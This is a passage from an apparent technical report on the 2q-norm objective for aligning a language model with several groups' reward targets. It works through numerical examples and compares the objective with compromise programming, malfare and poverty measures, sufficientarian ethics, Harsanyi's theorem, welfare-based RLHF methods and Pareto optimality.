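| q to infinity | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.50 |

Going from q = 1 to the limit improves B's position by 0.15 and worsens A's by 0.45. The exponent cannot change this rate of exchange, only how much of A's reward the developer gives up for B's smaller gain. Each step down the table increases the total shortfall but reduces the larger of the two shortfalls, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which measure is used to judge policies.

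If each point B gains takes k points from A, the ratio of B's shortfall to A's is (k · ζ_A/ζ_B)^(1/(2q−1)), where ζ_A and ζ_B are the two weights. Tripling k therefore changes the ratio as much as tripling A's weight relative to B's. Combining the weights of Example 1 with the trade-off of Example 2 gives a ratio of 27 at q = 1 and 3 at q = 2. At q = 2 the shortfalls are 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Equal weights gave the same shortfalls at q = 1, so raising q to 2 has offset the nine-to-one majority but not the trade-off.

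### How closely a finite q approximates the maximum

A developer who wants to minimise the largest shortfall can use a finite q as a substitute, and the error has a simple limit. The score never exceeds the largest shortfall, because it is a kind of average of the shortfalls. For a lower limit, drop every term of the sum except that of the group farthest from its target. That group's weight is at least ζ_min, the smallest weight of any group, so

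ζ_min^(1/(2q)) · d_max ≤ D_q ≤ d_max

These two limits also restrict how large the worst-off group's shortfall can be under the chosen policy. Let π_q be the policy with the lowest D_q, and let π_max be the policy whose largest shortfall is as small as possible.

1. By the lower limit, the largest shortfall under π_q is at most ζ_min^(−1/(2q)) times D_q(π_q).
2. Since π_q has the lowest score, D_q(π_q) is no higher than D_q(π_max).
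3. By the upper limit, D_q(π_max) is no higher than the largest shortfall under π_max.

The largest shortfall under π_q is therefore at most ζ_min^(−1/(2q)) times the best achievable value. The same factor appears in Xiong and Singh's Theorem 5.2. The table lists this factor for two values of the smallest weight, beside the actual ratio in Example 1, where the smallest weight is 0.1.

| q | Guaranteed factor, smallest weight 0.1 | Guaranteed factor, smallest weight 0.01 | Actual factor in Example 1 |
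|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 3.16 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.06 |

At q = 1, the guarantee rules out no reachable policy in Example 1. The lowest achievable maximum shortfall is 0.5, and 3.16 times that is 1.58, which is larger than any reachable policy's shortfall. Guaranteeing a maximum within 10% of the lowest achievable value requires a q of about 12 when the smallest weight is 0.1, and about 24 when it is 0.01. The required exponent grows with the logarithm of 1/ζ_min, so it rises slowly even when some groups are very small. With N equal groups, the smallest weight is 1/N, so the required exponent grows with the logarithm of N.

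### The consensus goal

Xiong and Singh also offer an alternative without any exponent. The consensus goal measures a single distance, from the reward vector to the region where all the target sets overlap:

minimise d(S(π), W₁ ∩ … ∩ W_N)

The region that satisfies every group is never empty, because it contains the vector whose entries all equal the highest threshold of any group. However, there may be no available model that reaches it. The formula contains no group weights, so a group's size has no effect.

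In Example 1, the overlap is the set of vectors whose rewards are both at least 1. Its nearest point to (x, 1 − x) is (1, 1), at a distance of √((1 − x)² + x²), which is smallest at x = 0.5. The consensus goal thus gives A and B equal shortfalls despite A's nine-to-one majority, as the limit of the 2q-norm does.

The agreement with the limit is a coincidence of that example. In Example 2, the distance to (1, 1) is the square root of the sum of the two squared shortfalls. Minimising it gives the same policy as q = 1 with equal weights, and the shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.9. A different policy would have reduced the largest shortfall to 0.75, so the consensus goal does not generally protect the worst-off group.

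How a developer draws the groups also affects the two goals differently. If the developer of Example 1 divides A into nine groups with the same target and gives all ten groups a weight of 0.1, the 2q-norm at q = 1 still gives x = 0.9. If the developer had started with two equally weighted groups, x would be 0.5, and the same division and weights would move it to 0.9. The consensus goal gives x = 0.5 in every case, because repeating a target set does not change the overlap.

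The drawback of that stability is that a more lenient group can have no influence on training, however many people belong to it. If two groups share weights and an exponent but demand 0.4 and 0.8, the stricter group's set lies inside the other's, so their overlap is just the stricter set. Xiong and Singh's experiments with several groups use the consensus goal, so they do not test the effect of q.

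### An older relative: compromise programming

Operations researchers studied exponents on distances half a century earlier. P. L. Yu's *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973) proposed such a rule for people who must agree on one action. Salas-Molina, Pla and Vercher's *Geometric compromise programming* (2022) also credits Zeleny's 1973 work with using distance to an ideal point as a substitute for utility. The approach became known as compromise programming.

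Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, describe how it works. The analyst first finds the highest utility that each person could get if the decision served that person alone. The list of these maxima, y*, is the utopia point, which is usually out of reach. Each person's regret is the gap between their maximum and what a decision y gives them. The compromise solution minimises the group regret

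R_s(y) = ((y₁* − y₁)^s + … + (y_N* − y_N)^s)^(1/s), with s ≥ 1

Yu and Leitmann write the exponent as p, but this report uses s to avoid confusion with the exponent that Xiong and Singh use inside a group. The rule maximises total utility at s = 1 and minimises the largest individual regret at s = ∞. Because s corresponds to 2q, the 2q-norm begins at s = 2, the case that Salukvadze had proposed separately. Example 1 is a weighted compromise programming problem because its two targets form the utopia point (1, 1).

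Raising s from 1 to 2 can be enough to turn the worst option into the best. *Reference Point Methods and Approximation in Multicriteria Optimization* (Büsing, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a driver with three routes whose fuel use and travel time are (10, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 10). The lowest attainable value of each is 1, so the regrets are (9, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 9). At s = 1 the middle route has the highest group regret, 10 against 9 for the other two. At s = 2 it has the lowest, 7.07 against 9. The change is sharper for a driver, who must take one route, than for a language model, which can mix two kinds of behaviour.

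Yu and Leitmann report that, for two people under mild conditions, raising the exponent s lowers both the total utility and the largest regret. They interpret the exponent as a balance between the two. Example 2 follows this pattern, as the total shortfall rises from 1.2 to 1.5 while the larger of the two shortfalls drops from 0.9 to 0.75.

The pattern is less dependable with more than two people. *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* gives an example showing that the two-person results are almost impossible to extend. The same difficulty affects the 2q-norm. Suppose three groups have equal weight and each wants a different objective to reach 1. One policy has rewards of (0, 0.4, 0.4) and another has (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). A model can follow either policy or any mixture of the two, and the drift penalty is small enough to ignore.

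| Rule | First group's shortfall | Second group's shortfall | Third group's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.937 | 0.789 | 0.286 |
| q = 2 | 0.957 | 0.729 | 0.385 |
| q = 3 | 0.946 | 0.763 | 0.328 |
| q to infinity | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Raising q from 1 to 2 makes the worst-off group slightly worse off. At q = 1, the third group is fairly close to its target but still pulls the mixture noticeably toward the second policy, which also suits the first group. At q = 2, the third group's pull is so much weaker that the second group moves the mixture away from that policy. The first group's own pull is strong enough to reverse this only at higher exponents. The loss is only 0.02, and the guarantee in terms of the smallest weight still holds, but a developer with three or more groups cannot assume that every increase in q helps the worst-off group.

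A later ranking method, VIKOR, replaces the exponent with a weight, γ, between 0 and 1. *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) explains that values above 0.5 favour the group's total utility, while values below 0.5 give more influence to the largest individual regret, which then works as a veto. A weight can be easier to explain than an exponent, but it may offer fewer compromises. In Example 2, the total shortfall and the largest shortfall both change linearly until the two groups are equal. A weighted sum of these two measures therefore selects either shortfalls of 0 and 1 or shortfalls of 0.75 each, except at one weight where all the splits in between tie, whereas varying the exponent can select each of those splits individually.

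Compromise programming measures distance from a utopia point, which depends on what is attainable, whereas Xiong and Singh's method uses thresholds based on what each group demands. Goal programming is a closer precedent in this respect. According to *On goal programming formulations*, it measures distance from aspiration levels, which represent the most desired value for each criterion. Unlike the distance to such a point, the distance to a target set never increases when a group's demand is exceeded.

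The choice of reference point can matter more than the exponent. In Example 2, B's highest possible reward is 1/3, so the utopia point is (1, 1/3), but B's target is 1. The table shows A's reward, x, under each reference point.

| B's reference level | A's reward at q = 1 | A's reward as q goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the stated target | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, the best attainable | 0.90 | 0.75 |

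When q is infinite, lowering B's reference level from 1 to 1/3 raises A's reward by 0.50. Raising q from 1 to infinity changes A's reward by 0.45 if B's reference level is 1, and by 0.15 if it is 1/3.

Yu and Leitmann also warn that the solution depends on the scale of each utility, and that the formula compares different people's utilities, which is not always acceptable. Both warnings apply to the 2q-norm. If the developer in Example 1 records the second reward in units half as large, B's target becomes 2 and its shortfall becomes 2x. In the limit, the method equalises 1 − x and 2x, so x falls from 0.5 to 1/3. B gains and A loses, even though neither group's wishes have changed.

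Group weights cannot correct this in the limit, because Xiong and Singh place them outside the power, where their influence fades as q grows. Lampariello and colleagues put the weights of compromise programming in the same position. Büsing and colleagues instead multiply each deviation by its weight before applying the norm, so the weights still have an effect in the limit. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 applied this way, the limit in Example 1 equalises 0.9(1 − x) and 0.1x. This gives shortfalls of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the same as the 2q-norm gives at q = 1.

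## How the score relates to social welfare functions

A social welfare function combines how well each person or group fares into one number, with higher numbers for better outcomes overall. The most familiar example is the plain average. The 2q-norm score is similar but combines losses, so lower numbers are better. Xiong and Singh took it from the theory of malfare that Cousins developed for machine learning. Cousins started from axioms that an aggregate of well-being or harm should satisfy, then worked out which formulas satisfy them.

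### Seven axioms

Suppose three equally weighted groups rate a model from 0 to 10. The table gives each axiom with an example.

| Axiom | Example |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one group's score from 4 to 5, with the others unchanged, raises the aggregate. |
| Symmetry | The scores (4, 6, 9) and (9, 6, 4) give the same aggregate, because it does not matter which group has which score. |
| Continuity | A tiny change in one score cannot make the aggregate jump. |
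| Independence of unconcerned agents | The third group scores 9 under both (4, 6, 9) and (3, 8, 9). Changing that 9 to 2 in both lists cannot change which list ranks higher. |
| Independence of common scale | Doubling every score in both lists cannot change which ranks higher. |
| Multiplicative linearity | Doubling every score doubles the aggregate. |
| Unit scale | If every group scores 1, the aggregate is 1. |

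The first five are standard in welfare economics, and Cousins added the last two. Some everyday rules don't satisfy all of them. Counting the groups that score at least 5 breaks continuity, because a move from 4.999 to 5 changes the count by one. The median breaks independence, because changing the third group's score by the same amount in both lists can reverse their ranking. In the example, the second list ranks higher when the third group scores 9, with medians of 6 and 8, but the first ranks higher when that group scores 2, with medians of 4 and 3.

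### From the axioms to power means

The Debreu-Gorman theorem shows that the first five axioms leave little choice of social welfare function. The argument has three steps.

1. With three or more groups, the first four axioms imply that the ranking comes from a weighted sum of f(s), where s is a group's score and f is the same increasing function for every group. A group with the same score in two options adds the same term to both sums, so it drops out of the comparison, as independence requires.
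2. Multiplying every score by a constant k must not change the ranking. This is possible only if f(kx) equals f(x) times one constant plus another, for every x. The continuous increasing functions with this property are the logarithm, positive powers, and negative powers with a minus sign in front.
3. Multiplicative linearity and unit scale fix what happens after the summing. The only option left is to undo the power or the logarithm, which gives the power mean.

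Dropping the last two axioms would not change any ranking, so the 2q-norm score, its square and its 2q-th power all select the same policy. Those axioms let a developer compare one group's shortfall directly with the overall score.

The minimum and the maximum are limits of this family, but neither satisfies all the axioms. For example, raising the 9 in (4, 6, 9) to 10 leaves the minimum at 4, which violates strict monotonicity.

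Cousins shows that a power mean equals the ordinary average multiplied by one minus the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For (0.2, 0.8), the average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.4, which is a fifth lower because of the inequality, so the index is 0.2.

### Transfers and the permitted exponents

So far the exponent can be any number, but the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle restricts it. Under this principle, if a transfer changes two groups' scores from 2 and 8 to 4 and 6, welfare should not fall, because the total is the same and the distribution is more equal.

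| Exponent | Power mean of (2, 8) | Power mean of (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.83 | 5.10 |

With an exponent of 2, the transfer lowers the aggregate, so 2 is unsuitable for welfare. It is suitable when the numbers measure harm (malfare), because a lower aggregate is then better. In general, welfare needs an exponent of at most 1, and malfare needs an exponent of at least 1.

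Xiong and Singh apply q to squared distances, so at q = 1 the score stays the same when squared distance is shifted from one group to another, but changes when distance is shifted. The square of the score at q = 1 equals the squared average distance plus the variance of the distances. For distances of 0.2 and 0.6, that is 0.16 plus 0.04.

Cousins also tested malfare minimisation by training a classifier to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with errors counted separately for five racial groups. At an exponent of 1, the classifier did poorly on small and traditionally marginalised groups. As the exponent rose, the training losses of the white and Asian groups generally rose and those of the other groups fell. Most of the early improvement went to Black people, who made up 9.64% of the data. Native Americans, at 0.96%, had even higher losses, which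 fell sharply only at larger exponents. The smallest groups' results also carried over less reliably to new data.

### Why malfare is not welfare with the sign changed

Minimising a single loss is the same as maximising its negative. This equivalence usually fails when combining losses across several groups, because most power means need non-negative inputs. A developer who wants to turn harm into utility therefore has to subtract it from a constant, and the choice of constant can determine the result.

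Suppose policy A causes harms of 0 and 0.8 to two equally weighted groups, while policy B causes 0.5 to each.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| root mean square of harm | 0.566 | 0.500 | B |
| geometric mean of (1 − harm) | 0.447 | 0.500 | B |
| geometric mean of (2 − harm) | 1.549 | 1.500 | A |
| average of (2 − harm) | 1.600 | 1.500 | A |
| minimum of (2 − harm) | 1.200 | 1.500 | B |

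Changing the constant from 1 to 2 reverses the geometric mean's ranking, even though the harms are the same. A larger constant puts less weight on equality, just as adding a constant to every reward does. Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rankings are unaffected, because the average utility is always the constant minus the average harm, and the lowest utility is always the constant minus the greatest harm.

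Malfare avoids the arbitrary constant when harm has a natural zero, as a count of errors does. The 2q-norm score has no natural zero because its harms depend on the thresholds. Suppose each group cares about one objective and both objectives have the target c, so a group's shortfall is c minus its reward. Policy A gives rewards of 1 and 0.2, and policy B gives 0.5 to each group. At q = 1, B wins when c = 1, which makes the shortfalls equal to the harms in the table. A wins when c = 2 because it has the lower score, 1.456 against 1.500.

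Raising everyone's target has moved the method toward the plain average, much as lowering q would. Policy B wins again at q = 2, with a score of 1.500 against 1.548. We can therefore infer little from q about how egalitarian a model's training was unless we also know the thresholds.

### Testing the 2q-norm score

Whether the score satisfies the axioms depends on whether we treat shortfalls or rewards as its inputs. The next table compares the two for the simple case where each group has one objective of its own.

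| Axiom | Shortfalls as inputs | Rewards as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | holds at any finite q | gains above the target change nothing |
| Symmetry | holds | fails when targets differ |
| Continuity | holds | holds |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | holds at any finite q | holds at any finite q |
| Independence of common scale | holds | fails unless the targets scale too |
| Multiplicative linearity | holds | fails unless the targets scale too |
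| Unit scale | holds | fails |
| Transfer principle | holds | holds when groups share a target |

The first column holds because the score is simply a power mean of the shortfalls with exponent 2q.

The failures in the second column have practical effects. If both groups have a target of 0.5, then rewards of (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9) all score zero, so the score does not rank (0.9, 0.9) above the other two. Symmetry fails because groups can set different targets. With targets of 0.9 and 0.4 and equal weights, rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 score 0.22 at q = 1, and swapping the rewards raises the score to 0.42.

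Changing the scale of the rewards can change the ranking of policies, as changing the threshold did. With c = 1, halving every reward turns policy A into (0.5, 0.1) and policy B into (0.25, 0.25). Their scores at q = 1 are then 0.728 and 0.750, so the ranking reverses. Halving c as well restores the original ranking, because every shortfall is then half its original size. A developer who replaces a reward model with one on a different scale therefore has to convert the thresholds too.

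The score matches a social welfare function even less closely when groups judge several objectives, because a group's distance to its target set can grow while its power mean improves. The group that looks only at the worst objective sets its threshold too high, at 0.8. Moving from rewards of (0.44, 0.62) to (0.50, 0.50) makes this group better off by its own standard, but its distance to the target set increases from 0.40 to 0.42, so the score counts the change as a loss.

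At p = 1 this reversal cannot happen while rewards are non-negative, but groups are still compared unevenly, because the distance formula divides a group's gap below its threshold by a number that depends on its weights. For a gap of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.10 for a group that cares about a single objective and 0.32 for a group that cares equally about ten. The second group has more influence on training only because it cares about more objectives.

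Strictly speaking, the score is a malfare function of distances, not a social welfare function of what the groups value. Defining each group's shortfall as c minus its power mean would remove both distortions, but it would also remove the projection onto the nearest acceptable point, which is the basis of Xiong and Singh's algorithm.

### Poverty measures

Economists who study poverty also ignore what happens above a line, and they do so on purpose. James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, proposed a family that works much like the 2q-norm. For a poverty line z and incomes y₁ to y_N, it is

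P_a = (1/N) · Σ ((z − yᵢ)/z)^a, summed over the people below the line

The exponent a sets how much weight the measure gives to the depth of poverty. With a poverty line of 10 and incomes of 4, 8 and 12, the measure is 0.67 at a = 0, which is the share of people in poverty. It is 0.27 at a = 1, which is the average gap as a fraction of the line, and 0.13 at a = 2.

With an exponent a above 1, the poverty measure rises when a poor person gives money to someone less poor. Suppose three people have incomes of 4, 8 and 12, and the poorest gives 3 to the next poorest, so the incomes become 1, 11 and 12. The share of people in poverty falls from two thirds to one third, although the poorest person is now much poorer. At a = 2, the measure rises from 0.13 to 0.27.

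When all groups have equal weights and share one target on a single reward, the 2q-th power of Xiong and Singh's score equals a constant times this poverty measure with a = 2q. Thus q = 1 gives a = 2, and q = 2 gives a = 4. The permitted range excludes the share in poverty and the average gap.

The poverty measure divides each gap by the poverty line, so someone at half the line counts the same in any currency, and no gap can exceed 1. Xiong and Singh do not divide a group's shortfall by its demand, so a group that demands 0.8 and gets 0.4 has twice the shortfall of a group that demands 0.4 and gets 0.2, even though both get half of what they demand.

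Dividing would also weaken the incentive to exaggerate. For a group with a reward of 0.4 at q = 1, we can measure its influence by how fast its term in the sum falls as its reward rises.

| Target the group states | Pull without division | Pull with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.94 |

Without division, a higher target always increases the pull. With division, the pull increases until the target is 2q times the reward, then decreases. Exaggerating a target can therefore still increase the pull, but only up to that point.

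An analyst or a government sets one poverty line for everybody, while each group in Xiong and Singh's method has its own line. A poverty measure also only has to describe poverty, so a government can pursue other aims alongside it. The 2q-norm score is the whole goal of training, so it matters more that the score doesn't count gains above the line.

### Enough for everyone, and priority below the line

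The shape of the score matches a view philosophers call sufficientarianism. Harry Frankfurt (1987), in *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that differences between people who all have enough are of no moral concern in themselves. This view alone does not settle how to treat people who have less than enough.

When rewards are below their targets, the score resembles the priority view that Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit contrasted it with valuing equality for its own sake, which implies that harming the better off is an improvement in one respect even if it helps nobody. Lowering a group's reward never improves the 2q-norm score, because it never reduces the distance to a target set. But it doesn't always worsen the score either, since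 lowering a group's reward from 0.9 to its target of 0.5 leaves the score unchanged.

Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, combined the two ideas. Crisp gave priority to people below a threshold, with more weight the worse off they are, and none to people above it. In one of his examples, someone is handing out fine wine, and the rich have no special claim to it over the super-rich. The 2q-norm has the same two-part structure. Crisp's version is stricter, because substantial benefits below the threshold take absolute priority over benefits above it. Unlike the 2q-norm, it also still counts benefits to people above the threshold, though it gives them no priority.

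In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*, Paula Casal (2007) accepted that it matters whether people have enough but rejected the claim that distribution stops mattering once they do. If the threshold is low, that claim implies that large inequalities between people just above it and people far above it do not matter. The objection applies to a model that serves two groups with equal targets of 0.5, since rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 5) both score zero.

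One reply is to set the threshold high. *Sufficiency: Restated and Defended* (Robert Huseby, 2010) ties the upper of its two thresholds to people's contentment with their lives, so that nobody above it has a serious complaint. But in the 2q-norm, high targets push the rule toward the plain average unless q also rises.

Liam Shields (2012) argues in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* that reaching the threshold changes the strength of our reasons to benefit someone further but does not remove them. A developer could apply this by adding a small reward for gains above the target, which is roughly the form of Maura-Rivero and colleagues' reward transformation. I find Casal's objection decisive against ignoring further gains once the score is zero, and Shields's amendment is the simpler way to fix the problem.

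### The case for plain summation

The strongest argument for adding up utilities without any extra weight for the worse off comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use his 1955 theorem to justify average utility as the goal of RLHF. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.
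- Society's preferences satisfy those axioms too, and treat people symmetrically.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Together, these assumptions imply that society ranks lotteries by the sum of individual utilities. The third assumption makes the social value of a lottery depend only on each person's expected utility. The second makes the social value of a mixture equal the average of the social values of its parts. A function of utilities that preserves these averages must be linear, and symmetry then makes the weights equal.

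The 2q-norm violates the second assumption. Suppose two equally weighted groups each have a target of 1. One policy always serves the first group and gives rewards of (1, 0), while another always serves the second and gives (0, 1). Both score 0.707 at q = 1. A model that follows each policy half the time has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.5, which is better because the score is a distance from the target. Under the expected-utility axioms, a mixture of two equally good options cannot be better than either.

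Peter Diamond defended this departure in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, even though the sum of expected utilities is the same. Critics look at the final outcome, in which one person always gets nothing. Some who give priority to the worse off therefore keep the second assumption and reject the third. They evaluate the fairness of each outcome and then average over the lottery. For a language model, Diamond's reasoning seems more persuasive when the same users ask many questions, because each user then receives a share of the favourable answers.

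Amartya Sen separately questioned whether the sum in the theorem measures total well-being. The utilities being added represent choices under risk and need not measure how well someone's life goes. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own use of the theorem, since their utilities describe fixed outcomes rather than lotteries.

Standard RLHF can fail even by utilitarian standards. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer a response, with a utility of 1 relative to the alternative, and 30% strongly dislike it, with a utility of −10. The average utility is −2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response still wins about 51% of comparisons, so a single reward model trained on the pooled choices gives it the higher score. Each comparison records which response a person chose but very little about how strongly they preferred it. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument therefore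 also has reason to be dissatisfied with standard RLHF.

### Methods that maximise welfare directly

Two groups had applied social welfare functions to RLHF about a year before Xiong and Singh. Zhong and colleagues, who circulated the first version of their paper in March 2024, learn a separate reward function for each party from comparisons labelled by party, then choose the policy with the highest power mean of the parties' expected rewards. Because the learned rewards are uncertain, they judge each policy by the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data. They focus mainly on Nash welfare, the geometric mean, but also treat the average and the minimum.

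The motivating example has three answers. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The answers are indistinguishable in pooled comparisons, so ordinary training may select A or C, which gives half the population 0. If the method keeps the two groups separate, maximizing either Nash welfare or the minimum value across groups selects B, which gives everyone 0.5.

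That result depends on the policy always giving the same answer, which Zhong and colleagues assume in this part of their analysis. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time also gives each party an expected reward of 0.5, so it ties with B.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, avoid the tie because they combine the rewards for each response before averaging. Answers A and C then each receive a low combined reward, and B wins outright. They also use a different formula. For rewards r₁ to r_N it is

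(1/t) · log( (exp(t·r₁) + … + exp(t·r_N)) / N )

The number t determines how inequality between rewards affects the result. As t approaches 0, the result approaches the plain average, and as t falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest reward. The formula is not a power mean, because Park and colleagues replace independence of common scale with independence of common translation, which means that adding the same constant to every reward cannot change the ranking.

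This suits comparison data well, because comparisons don't determine the zero of the reward scale. With t = −5, the balanced vector (0.45, 0.45) scores 0.45 and (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.33. Adding one point to every reward raises the scores to 1.45 and 1.33, so the balanced vector still ranks higher. The same change reverses the ranking under the geometric mean.

The formula is sensitive to units instead. At t = −1, the vector (1, 0.2) scores 0.52 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50, but if all the rewards are doubled, the balanced vector scores higher, at 1.00 against 0.91. If the unknown constants differ between parties, they act like a change in the parties' weights. In the one-objective case, measuring from a target keeps the ranking the same under both a common shift and a common change of unit, as long as the developer converts the target along with the rewards.

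Park and colleagues also address dishonest feedback. In one version of their method, people report a probability for each possible answer, and a system of charges makes honest reporting their best strategy. Xiong and Singh offer no comparable protection against groups that inflate their targets.

More recent work applies related axioms to people's power instead of their rewards. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase people's ability to pursue whatever goals they might have. They measure a person's power in bits, so someone who can reliably choose between eight goals has three bits. Their rule for combining people's power rests partly on the Pigou-Dalton principle and partly on convenience. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive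 the rule from a fuller set of axioms:

P = −log₂( 2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξI_N) )

Here I is a person's power in bits, and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. For a fixed population, the formula gives exactly the same ranking of outcomes as a power mean, with exponent −ξ, of the number of attainable goals. One of the new axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. Gains to people who are already powerful therefore count for almost nothing. The weight on these gains fades smoothly as power increases, whereas the 2q-norm stops counting them at a threshold.

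The formula also limits trade-offs between people. Giving any amount of power to k people who have one bit each cannot make up for taking away another person's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is one person at ξ = 1 and seven at ξ = 3. The 2q-norm has a similar limit because no shortfall can fall below zero. If groups have equal weights and start with equal shortfalls, doubling one group's shortfall at least cancels the benefit of fully satisfying up to three others at q = 1, and up to fifteen at q = 2.

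## When the chosen policy is Pareto optimal

If another available policy improves one objective without worsening any other, there is no reason to keep the trained one. Whether minimising the 2q-norm score avoids this situation depends on how the targets compare with the objective values the model can reach.

Raising a reward never worsens the score. A power mean never falls when one of its inputs rises, so raising any reward in an acceptable vector gives another acceptable vector. In this sense a target set extends upward, and the result for shortfalls follows in three steps.

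1. Let z be the current reward vector and w the nearest point of the target set W. Raise some of the rewards by adding a vector δ with no negative entries.
2. The point w + δ also lies in W, because W extends upward.
3. The distance from z + δ to w + δ equals the distance from z to w, so the new shortfall is no larger than the old one.

If no shortfall rises, the score cannot rise. The same argument applies to the consensus goal, because the intersection of sets that extend upward also extends upward.

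A policy that maximises the score is not necessarily Pareto optimal, because the score can stay the same when a reward rises. Lampariello and colleagues prove that maximising a utility function gives a Pareto optimal result if the function rises whenever any single input rises. If it rises only when all inputs rise together, the result is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative improves every objective at once. The 2q-norm score can behave either way, and it can also stop responding to rewards altogether.

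### Ties at zero

If a single group has a threshold of c = 1, the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2) both score zero, so an algorithm that minimises the score may return either. The policy at (1, 1) is not even weakly Pareto optimal. The same can happen whenever the groups set thresholds below what the model could achieve.

### When every objective has weight

If the score is above zero, the reward vector lies outside at least one group's target set. Let gₙ be the difference between the nearest point in group n's target set and the reward vector, with one entry per objective. No entry of gₙ is negative, because if the nearest point had a lower reward than the policy on some objective, raising that reward to the policy's level would give a closer point that is still in the target set.

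Adding the groups' gaps gives one weight per objective:

λ = Σₙ ζₙ · dₙ^(2q−2) · gₙ

Up to a positive factor, each entry of λ is the rate at which the score falls as the corresponding reward rises. If all the entries are positive at the policy with the lowest score, that policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose instead that another policy had some higher rewards and no lower ones. Along the straight line from the first policy's reward vector to the second's, the score would fall at the start and never rise afterwards. The second policy would then have a lower score than the first, which is a contradiction.

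When rewards are non-negative, a group with a finite p and a positive weight on every objective has a gap on every objective until it reaches its target. If even one such group misses its target, the chosen policy is Pareto optimal, whatever the other groups want. Several groups can also have gaps that together cover every objective, as when one cares only about helpfulness, another cares only about harmlessness, and both miss their targets.

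### When an objective has no weight

At p = −∞, the gap on an objective is zero once its reward exceeds c. With c = 1, the vectors (0.5, 1.2) and (0.5, 1.5) both lie 0.5 from the target set. If no available policy earns more than 0.5 on the first objective, both vectors minimise the score, although (0.5, 1.5) is better.

An objective weight of zero has the same effect. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has an example that includes two actions with rewards of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). A group that cares only about the first reward and has a target of 0.9 for it falls 0.1 short with either action. Ordinary weighted sums share this weakness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* explains that they guarantee Pareto optimality when all the weights are positive, but only weak Pareto optimality when a weight is zero.

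A negative reward on one objective can also remove the weight on another. At p = 1 and c = 0.42, the nearest acceptable vector to (−0.3, 1.2) is (0, 1.2), so increasing the second reward does not improve the score.

The chosen policy is still weakly Pareto optimal in all these cases. If the score is above zero, at least one entry of λ is positive, so a policy that improved every objective would have a lower score.

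The KL penalty makes any weakly Pareto optimal policy fully Pareto optimal, at least in theory. Suppose one policy matches another on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness. A mixture that follows each policy half the time has the average of their expected rewards, but its KL divergence is strictly below the average of theirs. Every entry of the reward vector includes the penalty, so the mixture beats the worse policy on both objectives, which means the worse policy was not even weakly Pareto optimal. Xiong and Singh use the same convexity of the penalty in their convergence proof.

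This argument requires a positive β and the freedom to mix policies, so it does not apply when a developer is choosing among a few finished models. It also does not resolve ties at zero. It covers only rewards after the penalty, so a policy that drifts further from the starting model may still earn more on every objective before the penalty.

### Two repairs

A developer can raise the thresholds until no higher ones are reachable. If (2, 2) is the best available vector, setting c = 2 excludes (1, 1). With one group, the highest reachable threshold selects the policies with the highest power mean. If p is finite and the weights are positive, none of these policies can be dominated, because a policy that dominated one of them would have a power mean above the maximum.

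A threshold above every reachable reward gives every objective a gap, which secures Pareto optimality. But at p = −∞, a threshold this excessive also weakens the protection of the worst objective.

The other fix is to break ties with a second criterion, such as the highest average reward among the policies with the lowest score. Any policy that dominated the chosen one would have a score at least as low, so it would be part of the tie, and it would have been chosen for its higher average reward.

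A developer can approximate this in one step by minimising the score minus ε times the average reward, for a small positive ε. Every reward then counts, so the result is Pareto optimal for any p and q. The score exceeds its minimum by at most ε times the resulting gain in average reward. If average rewards differ by at most 1 between policies, setting ε = 0.01 keeps the score within 0.01 of its minimum. I would use this version by default because it does not require knowing what is reachable.

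### Objectives or groups

Pareto optimality can also apply to groups rather than objectives. A policy is then Pareto optimal if no other policy makes one group better off, by that group's own power mean, without making another worse off. This standard is stricter than Pareto optimality over objectives as long as every objective matters to some group, because a policy that improved one objective and worsened none would benefit at least one group without harming any other.

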